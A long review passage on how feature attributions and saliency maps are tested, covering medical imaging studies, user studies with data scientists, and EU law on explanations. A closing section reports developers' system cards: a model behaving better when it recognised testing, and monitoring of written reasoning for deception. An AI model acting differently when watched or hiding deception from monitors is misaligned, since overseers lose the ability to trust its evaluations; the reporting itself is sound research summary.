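An older theory also holds that networks learn first and discard information later. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby measured the mutual information between each layer's hidden state $T$ and the input $X$, and between $T$ and the correct label $Y$. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reveals about another, measured in bits. They reported two phases of training. During fitting, the hidden states gained information about both the input and the label. During a much longer compression phase, they lost information about the input that the network didn't need to predict the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this loss helps networks generalise.

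Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) challenged this account in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*. They observed compression only in networks with saturating activation functions, such as tanh, whose output levels off near 1 or −1. They argued that the compression resulted from these functions and from the way researchers had estimated information, by rounding each activation into a bin.

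Rounding can produce apparent compression. For example, suppose a unit multiplies its input by a weight and applies tanh, and the four possible inputs are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. With a weight of 0.5, the outputs are about 0.24, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.76. They fall into four different bins of width 0.1, so the bin identifies the input and carries 2 bits. If training raises the weight to 5, all four outputs are between 0.98 and 1, so they share one bin and the estimate falls to 0 bits. The exact outputs still differ, so no information has been lost. A ReLU unit with the same weight would output 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, and the estimate would stay at 2 bits.

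Saxe and colleagues also found the same compression when they trained on all the data at once, so random sampling during training can't be the cause. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden states lost information about that part during fitting, not in a later phase. Their total information about the input could keep rising throughout.

The dispute continued after 2018. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) recounts a public exchange in which the theory's defenders said its critics had estimated mutual information incorrectly. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites later studies that found compression in ReLU networks, including one on ImageNet. But *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) cites a 2021 analysis that found compression consistently only in the output layer. A review, *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023),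 calls the results inconsistent. Compression may occur in some networks, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that it is a general phase of training or that networks need it to generalise.

Cheng and colleagues criticise mutual information for giving only a total. If a layer drops one bit about the background and makes one bit about the animal easier to use, the total won't show what changed. The main advantage of a list of interactions is that it can show both changes.

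A layer computes its output from the previous hidden state alone, so it can't increase mutual information with the input. A "new" interaction reflects existing information that the layer has combined into a form the classifier can use directly. Suppose a hidden state in a two-class task contains $x_1$ and $x_2$ as separate numbers. A linear classifier can only add multiples of them, so their pair interaction is zero. If the next layer keeps both numbers and also outputs their product, the classifier can use the product, and a pair interaction may appear.

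## Saliency maps on medical images

Doctors who use a network to read scans may see a saliency map as a heatmap laid over the image. Researchers can check whether the heatmap marks the disease by comparing it with outlines that radiologists draw by hand. In such comparisons, heatmaps have usually marked disease much less accurately than radiologists did. But this doesn't show that the heatmaps misrepresent the network, because the network may have relied on something other than the disease.

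### Heatmaps against radiologists' outlines

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LRP. Their networks were trained on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, to identify which conditions an image shows but not where they are. For each of ten conditions, the researchers made a heatmap and used its brightest area as the method's outline. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists drew another set, which shows how closely experts agree.

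The first measure was intersection over union, the area that two outlines $A$ and $B$ share, divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The second was the hit rate, the share of images in which the heatmap's highest-valued pixel falls inside the reference outline. A heatmap can do well on one and badly on the other. For one patient with fluid around the lung, the IoU was only 0.078, but the highest-valued pixel was inside the outline.

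Grad-CAM generally did best, but its average IoU was about a quarter lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was almost 30% lower. The largest gap was for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76% lower and its hit rate 66% lower. Grad-CAM did worst relative to the radiologists when the abnormality was small, had a complex shape or appeared in several places.

Its coarse grid probably explains part of this. DenseNet-121, the network used for the detailed comparison, shrinks the image 32-fold in each direction by its last convolutional layer. If the heatmap marks a square 32 pixels wide around a lesion 16 pixels wide, the IoU is 256/1024, or 0.25, even though the square is in the right place.

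Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists for two conditions. Its IoU was 56% higher for one of them, consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The radiologists' score depends on how well two groups of experts agree, so Grad-CAM's higher IoU may only mean that the condition has no clear edge. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly better than the radiologists' for any condition.

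The network was very good at recognising support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks an image with a device above one without, was 0.969. Yet the heatmap's brightest pixel fell on the device in only 36% of cases. The heatmap scores come only from images in which the network had correctly detected the condition, so they don't measure the accuracy of heatmaps a doctor would see with a false alarm. The heatmaps were also less accurate when the network was less confident, which is when a doctor might most want an explanation.

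### Four separate criteria

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on X-rays of pneumonia and of pneumothorax (lung collapse caused by air outside the lung). They checked whether each method's heatmaps find the disease, change when the network's weights are randomised, stay similar between two separately trained copies of one network (repeatability), and stay similar between two networks of different designs (reproducibility).

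They measured localisation by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the heatmap's highest values lie inside the outline. A perfect heatmap scores 1, and random values score about the fraction of the image that is diseased. For comparison, the table includes the average of the outlines in the training and validation data, which is the same image for every patient, and a network trained specifically to locate the disease.

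| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of earlier outlines | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over regions, was the only method that beat the average outline. The specialised networks had a large advantage because, unlike the classifiers, they were trained on outlines. The comparison is therefore a good reason to use a specialised network when a doctor needs to locate disease, but it is weaker evidence about whether saliency maps explain a classifier.

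The randomisation test is more relevant to explanation. A method passed if the heatmap from a fully randomised network resembled the original less than heatmaps of two different patients typically resembled each other. XRAI and integrated gradients failed on both datasets. Grad-CAM passed on both, but so did guided backpropagation, which had failed in Adebayo's original experiments. Plain gradients, which had passed originally, failed on pneumothorax. The pass mark may partly explain these differences, since it is easier to meet when a method's heatmaps look alike from patient to patient, and chest X-rays have much the same layout.

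For pneumonia, SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients located the disease better when the network had random weights than when it had trained ones, a comparison that doesn't depend on that pass mark. Any success these heatmaps had in finding pneumonia therefore can't have come from what the network had learned about it.

XRAI was the most repeatable method. On a scale where 1 means identical, its heatmaps from two separately trained copies of a network had a similarity of 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia, compared with 0.176 and 0.270 for SmoothGrad. High repeatability doesn't show that heatmaps are faithful, because retrained networks may rely on different evidence, as with the rankings of correlated features. XRAI's high repeatability and low sensitivity to weights suggest that its heatmaps depend heavily on the X-ray itself.

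No method met all four criteria. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) applied the same criteria to X-rays of the arm and shoulder and concluded that the maps are not trustworthy explanations.

### Separating the map from the network

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube. Arun and colleagues point out that a network can use the tube as a sign of the condition, although much of it may lie outside the diseased area. A heatmap that faithfully highlighted the tube would then score badly for localisation, while an unfaithful one that highlighted the collapsed lung would score well and hide the network's reliance on the tube. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether poor localisation comes from the network or from the saliency method.

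One way to tell whether the heatmap or the network is at fault is to alter the image and check whether the heatmap changes when the network's output does. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so slightly that experts had trouble identifying the altered ones. The alterations lowered the AUROC of a commercial prototype by 8.6% without affecting its heatmaps. The heatmaps were at fault here, regardless of where the disease was, because they stayed the same when the network's output changed. The researchers designed the alterations to have this effect, so the experiment doesn't show how often it happens with ordinary scans.

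Another way is to build a network whose heatmap is part of its calculation. *MedicalPatchNet* classifies each patch of an X-ray separately and combines the results, so the contribution of every patch is known exactly. On the ten conditions that Saporta and colleagues studied, its AUROC was 0.907, against 0.908 for a conventional network. Radiologists still had a much better hit rate. A miss means that the network itself gave the most weight to a patch outside the outline, so it can't be blamed on an unfaithful heatmap.

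For conventional networks, researchers can at least report tests of localisation and faithfulness separately. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* tests localisation in 47 patients by comparing the share of each heatmap that falls inside the lesion with the lesion's share of the image, which is what an uninformative heatmap would score. It then tests faithfulness by removing highlighted pixels and by randomising the network's weights.

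### Faithfulness scores for breast scans

When a heatmap is tested by removing the pixels it highlights, the result depends on what replaces them. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied this with a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches of each scan, from the highest heatmap score to the lowest, and plotted the network's confidence. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve.

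They tried four ways of removing a patch. Three replaced it with a single brightness, either an extreme black, an extreme white or the darkest value in that scan. The fourth, attention masking, stopped the transformer from attending to the patch. The table gives the area under the curve for three methods and for removing patches at random. Gradient Attention Rollout adds gradients to rollout, and HiResCAM resembles Grad-CAM but multiplies gradients and activations position by position.

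| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When the removed patches are replaced with black, the heatmaps seem no better than chance, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random removal. All three do clearly better than chance with attention masking, which Poolpol and colleagues consider the most principled choice. The black was far darker than anything in the real scans, so the network's confidence probably fell because the image had become so strange, regardless of which patches were missing. A researcher who tested only black patches could have rejected heatmaps that carry real information about the network.

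How the methods compared also depended on whether the heatmaps were specific to one diagnosis. Grad-CAM scored 0.336 with diagnosis-specific heatmaps, while last-layer attention, which is the same for every diagnosis, scored 0.407. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's heatmaps over the three diagnoses to make the comparison fairer, its score worsened to 0.475, behind attention. The averaging also changed how Grad-CAM handled negative gradients, which may explain some of the worsening.

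The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, so the study provides limited evidence about more accurate networks. The low accuracy doesn't invalidate the faithfulness scores, because a heatmap can be faithful to an inaccurate network. In the malignant scan that Poolpol and colleagues show, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, although their faithfulness scores differed considerably.

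The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of replacement. In tests on brain tumours and COVID-19, *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* found that established methods such as XRAI did well on one measure but sometimes did worse than random masks on another.

### Knowing where but not what

Even a faithful heatmap in the right place may not tell a doctor enough. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that a heatmap shows which region mattered but not what the network found there, so the doctor has to guess. Suppose a heatmap for pneumonia covers the lower part of the right lung. The network may have responded to a cloudy area that a radiologist would also regard as pneumonia, to the edge of the heart or to a texture produced by the scanner. A doctor who sees the cloudy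 area will naturally assume that the network used it too, and can mistake the heatmap for independent support for the diagnosis.

Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thoroughly validating a network instead, on data both from the hospitals that supplied its training images and from elsewhere. They also caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. Their objection also applies to *MedicalPatchNet*, because knowing exactly how much a patch contributed doesn't reveal which of its features was responsible.

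Others think this asks too much of an explanation. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations may not replicate a network's reasoning but argue they are still valuable. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) also defends explanations against experts who doubt their reliability. A rough explanation could, for instance, show a doctor that a network is responding to something outside the lungs without identifying the feature.

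Heatmaps have helped researchers find such faults. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays often did worse on images from a hospital they had not trained on. The researchers trained another network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and its heatmaps highlighted the corners, where technicians place metal markers that differ between hospitals. Pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's images than in another's, so recognising the hospital helped a network guess the diagnosis. The heatmaps suggested a specific cue, and the lower accuracy at other hospitals was separate evidence of a problem.

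Without that second kind of evidence, a suspicious heatmap is hard to interpret. Cedro and Chlebus found some accurate networks whose heatmaps had almost no precision in locating the annotated regions, which could mean the networks used a shortcut. But the diseased area covers only 1.4% of the average image in their pneumothorax data, so a heatmap of random values would also score close to zero. A reassuring heatmap is also hard to trust, because saliency methods often missed the triggers that Casper and colleagues had planted in photographs.

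### Doctors' accuracy and doctors' opinions

If heatmaps are useful to doctors, diagnoses should improve when doctors see them. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* tested this with three radiologists, who read 912 CT images without heatmaps and then again with Grad-CAM. The paper reports that accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% (from about 30 errors per 912 images to about one) and that reading time fell by about a quarter.

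The study's design makes it hard to tell how much the heatmaps helped. The radiologists always saw the images without heatmaps first, so they may have been faster and more accurate the second time partly because they had already seen the images. A bright spot on a scan also reveals that the network predicted a tumour, so to measure what the heatmap itself adds, researchers would have to compare it with the network's prediction alone.

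Rory Sayres and co-authors made that comparison in an earlier study, from 2019, with doctors grading eye disease caused by diabetes. They used integrated gradients to produce the heatmaps. According to Arun and colleagues, the heatmaps did not improve performance beyond what the prediction alone achieved. The two studies covered different diseases and used different methods, but the eye study is better evidence on whether the explanation itself helps.

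Many studies ask doctors for their opinion of an explanation, which measures how plausible it looks to them rather than how faithfully it reflects what the network does. In the *HybridCATNet* study, clinicians gave a pneumonia-detection network's Grad-CAM heatmaps an average of 4.6 out of 5 for coherence. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly, even though its heatmaps are largely copies of the image.

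Ratings can also depend on presentation. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to sort research abstracts by type of study, such as randomised trials and systematic reviews. Each expert labelled 200 abstracts while seeing a transformer's prediction, its confidence and, in most conditions, its attention to each word. The attention weights were averaged over the heads of the last layer.

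The experts rated the helpfulness of the model's confidence above 4 out of 5 on average, but they rated the highlighted words much lower. For systematic reviews, the words averaged 2.58 when a darker background marked higher attention and 1.75 when each word had a bar under it. Both displays showed the same kind of attention weights, so the difference came from the display. The study was small and did not measure whether the highlights made the experts more accurate.

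Regulators have approved medical AI without requiring it to be interpretable. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* notes that a substantial proportion of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared or approved rely on black-box models such as deep networks. The paper warns against requiring explanations for these models, because in practice developers would have to add a second model to explain the first one's outputs after the fact. We can't tell from the proportion of black-box devices how many show heatmaps to doctors, or whether anyone has tested those heatmaps for faithfulness.

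## Who uses these explanations, and who accepts them as evidence

Feature attribution is common in industry despite mixed results in tests. Its main users seem to be the engineers and data scientists who build models, and they often trust the scores without understanding them. There is less evidence that explanations help people find faults in a model. European law on automated decisions doesn't require feature scores.

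### Inside companies

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30, from about 20 companies, universities and non-profits, described how organisations had used them. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a group that promotes good practice, so they may not be typical.

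Feature scores, mostly Shapley values, were the most common kind of explanation, used in six of the eight deployments listed in the paper. The explanations went to machine-learning engineers in five deployments and to loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators in the other three, but none went to the people affected by the decisions.

Over half of the organisations favoured influence functions for finding the training examples behind an output, but only one had deployed them. That organisation worked on insurance and wanted to show drivers which past customers had most affected their premiums. The Hessian calculation was too slow, and many of the influential customers were outliers who appeared for every driver.

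A firm that explains credit models for banks found that LIME's explanations often didn't match human intuition. Organisations generally used expert judgement as the standard for a good explanation, which tests whether the explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. A company that discards explanations because they look wrong could miss a shortcut the model has learned.

Comparing explanations with intuition can still help engineers who are willing to conclude that the model is wrong when the two disagree. At a company that analyses videos of drivers, heatmaps showed that a network trained to detect raised cheeks was focusing on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers could find such problems in individual videos, but they had no useful way to combine heatmaps from 100 million frames.

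### Data scientists who misread the charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use explanation tools. Each worked with a model that predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which is simple enough to be shown directly as charts.

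The researchers had planted errors in the data. For 10% of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average, as someone might when ages are missing. This made predicted income jump at 38, but only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One participant noticed that 38 had the largest positive effect and said this made sense, while admitting not knowing why. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

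A survey of 197 data scientists gave similar results. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score on a chart for a single prediction meant, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. Kaur and colleagues showed some participants charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they found the explanations as reasonable as the other participants did and were as willing to deploy the model. Across the groups, about two thirds considered the model more ready than not.

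People who used the GAM read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP. More experienced data scientists also read the charts better and were more cautious about deployment. The survey participants couldn't explore the data, so they may have missed problems they would have caught at work. But the people in the smaller study could explore the data, and most of them also missed the jump at 38.

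### Finding a fault without knowing what it is

The 2016 paper that introduced LIME includes an experiment in which explanations helped. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a network to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed its predictions for ten photographs to 27 graduate students, 10 of whom trusted the network. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The snow was easy to see, and the same students answered both times, so some may have become more suspicious simply because the researchers asked again.

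In a harder test, described in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on one of three cues, a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on its cue, they added the cue to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as flawed if more than 85% of its answers switched to the class associated with the cue, and as sound if fewer than 10% did.

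On X-rays of hands, four gradient methods produced heatmaps for the flawed network that matched the tag's location fairly well, with similarities between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the sound network's heatmaps also resembled the tag's location, with similarities between 0.46 and 0.61, so an analyst could see the tag highlighted and wrongly conclude that the network relied on it. Someone who didn't suspect the tag might look only at X-rays without one, where there would be no tag to highlight. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even on images that contained it.

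The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. The explanations came from SmoothGrad, influence functions or TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept chosen in advance, such as stripes. The table gives the median ratings.

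| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the flawed model one point below the sound one, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. But these people still gave the flawed model a 3, the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods led people without a warning to reject it. The one-point difference is also weak evidence, because people who received a warning but no explanation rated the flawed model one point higher than the sound one. The flawed model's rating fell below the middle only when people had both a warning and TCAV.

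*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to evaluate explanations for detecting unknown cues and reaches a more favorable conclusion, that some may be effective. Even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a person still has to notice it.

Studies of other tasks are mixed as well. Leavitt and Morcos describe one from 2017 in which saliency maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about images, and one from 2020 in which they helped only slightly. According to Adebayo and colleagues, a large study from 2021 found feature attributions no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites more positive studies, in which people who understood a model better worked with it more successfully or debugged it better, but a feature score may or may not provide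 that understanding.

### How often researchers test explanations with people

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports that 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%, had tested an explanation method with people. Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to find the papers, searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human feedback", and read the 253 papers that matched.

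That figure is probably too low, because the search missed any paper that described its user study only in the main text or used different wording in the abstract. Suh and colleagues argue that even if they had missed nine in ten such studies, the share would still be only 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which Meike Nauta and co-authors found that one in five had tested explanations with users.

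The tests researchers do run are often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many researchers asked participants only whether something was explainable, or compared the new method with an obviously bad alternative. Of the papers that Suh and colleagues reviewed, 11 cited an earlier article criticising the lack of testing, but five of those still had no test with people.

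Better user studies would show whether explanations are useful, but not whether they are faithful. The students who distrusted the wolf classifier were right, but researchers could confirm that only because they knew how the classifier had been trained.

### What European law asks for

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too low. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, states that the customer is entitled to an explanation that lets her understand and challenge the decision. The right comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The data-protection blog datenschutz notizen quotes the central passage, which requires the company to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

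The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2025) suggests that telling a person how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough of an explanation. It doesn't require a feature score or disclosure of the algorithm, and it says that a complex formula would not be clear enough.

SHAP scores are poorly suited to showing whether a different input would have changed a decision. The credit firm in the interviews by Bhatt and colleagues produced statements like "55% of the decision was decided by your age". An applicant can't tell from such a figure whether the outcome would have been different at another age, and the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that SHAP scores can't reliably be used to work this out. The company could instead change the age, run the model again and report the result. The words "actually applied"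 also seem to rule out an explanation that is plausible but wrong, though the Court did not set a technical test for faithfulness.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision that seriously affects them based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't require feature scores. A company might use them to prepare its answer, but it would also have to describe things the scores don't cover, such as whether an employee reviewed the system's recommendation.

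It is less clear when people can start relying on Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that an amending law published in July 2026 kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The same law postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education to 2 December 2027. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. On a plain reading, it has therefore applied since August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed. Until December 2027, a company could argue that the right has no practical effect.

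### Models that are interpretable by design

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that important decisions about people should not depend on black-box models with explanations added afterwards. An explanation that matched the model on every input would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. She proposed using models that people can understand directly, and argued that these are often just as accurate when the data is a table of meaningful facts. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts.

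The GAM in the study by Kaur and colleagues is a model of this type. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

$$g(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \cdots + f_d(x_d)$$

For a yes-or-no prediction, a final step converts $g(x)$ into a probability. The jump at age 38 is part of the exact age curve the model uses, so nobody has to estimate it or choose a baseline. The GAM was correct on 90.7% of new cases, compared with 90.4% for the more complex model that SHAP explained. This supports Rudin's claim about accuracy, but only for one table of data.

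The simplicity limits what $g$ can represent. It adds up separate effects, with no interactions between features, so its outputs can't match those of the rule $x_1$ AND $x_2$. Designers can add terms for pairs of features, but each pair needs its own chart. Serrano and Smith's text classifiers showed a similar trade-off between readable attention weights and accuracy.

Rudin's proposal is harder to apply to images and language, because a single pixel or word means little by itself. The company that analyses drivers partly solves this by using networks to detect yawns and closed eyes, then combining their outputs in a simple model that predicts drowsiness. An engineer can see that a yawn led to an alarm, but not how the network recognised the yawn.

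People can also misread an interpretable model. Participants in both groups of Kaur's study, including those who used the GAM, trusted the tools too much. Suh and colleagues argue that models designed with experts still need testing, because experts can greatly overestimate their understanding of methods they helped create.

Rudin's argument is about which model an organisation should use for a decision. It is little help to a researcher who wants to know how an existing language model learned that Paris is the capital of France, because replacing the model would not answer that question.

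### Evidence in developers' safety reports

Developers of large language models publish safety reports, called system cards, with many of their releases. In its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported an experiment on whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers intervened on the model's hidden states to suppress representations related to that recognition. This could have had no effect, but misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests.

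Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also uses sparse autoencoders, along with attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal features affect one another and the output. Like feature attribution, attribution graphs divide an output among the parts that contributed to it. But these parts include internal features as well as words, so the graphs can suggest intermediate steps that researchers can then test by intervening.

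OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 relies on a different kind of evidence, the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. A monitoring system checked this reasoning for signs of deception. The reasoning is itself an output, so it may not match what the network computes.

### Why acceptance is limited

The technical reasons for doubt are the best supported because they rest on proofs and on experiments by many separate groups. They apply to particular methods and uses, not to every heatmap or score. One practical response is the ten-item checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, which asks authors to report the assumptions behind their scores, such as the baseline. Reporting these assumptions would let readers see what a score measures, but they would still need evidence that the score is faithful.

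Direct evidence that people misread explanations comes from only a few studies, and it explains misuse better than low acceptance. The data scientists in Kaur's study were too willing to accept the charts, partly because the tools were popular and publicly available. One participant assumed that a public tool "must be doing something right".

Institutional reasons are plausible but have the weakest support, because much of the evidence comes from interviews by Bhatt and colleagues in 2019. Organisations often had no clear way to decide what an explanation was for, and one researcher said that explanation sometimes became a box to tick. Some organisations also worried that explanations could reveal private training data. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a one-day meeting of academics, companies, lawyers and policymakers,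 held because these groups had rarely discussed what they needed from explanations. A bank's engineer may want to find a fault in a credit model, while a rejected applicant wants to know what would have changed the decision, and a list of feature scores may not help either of them.
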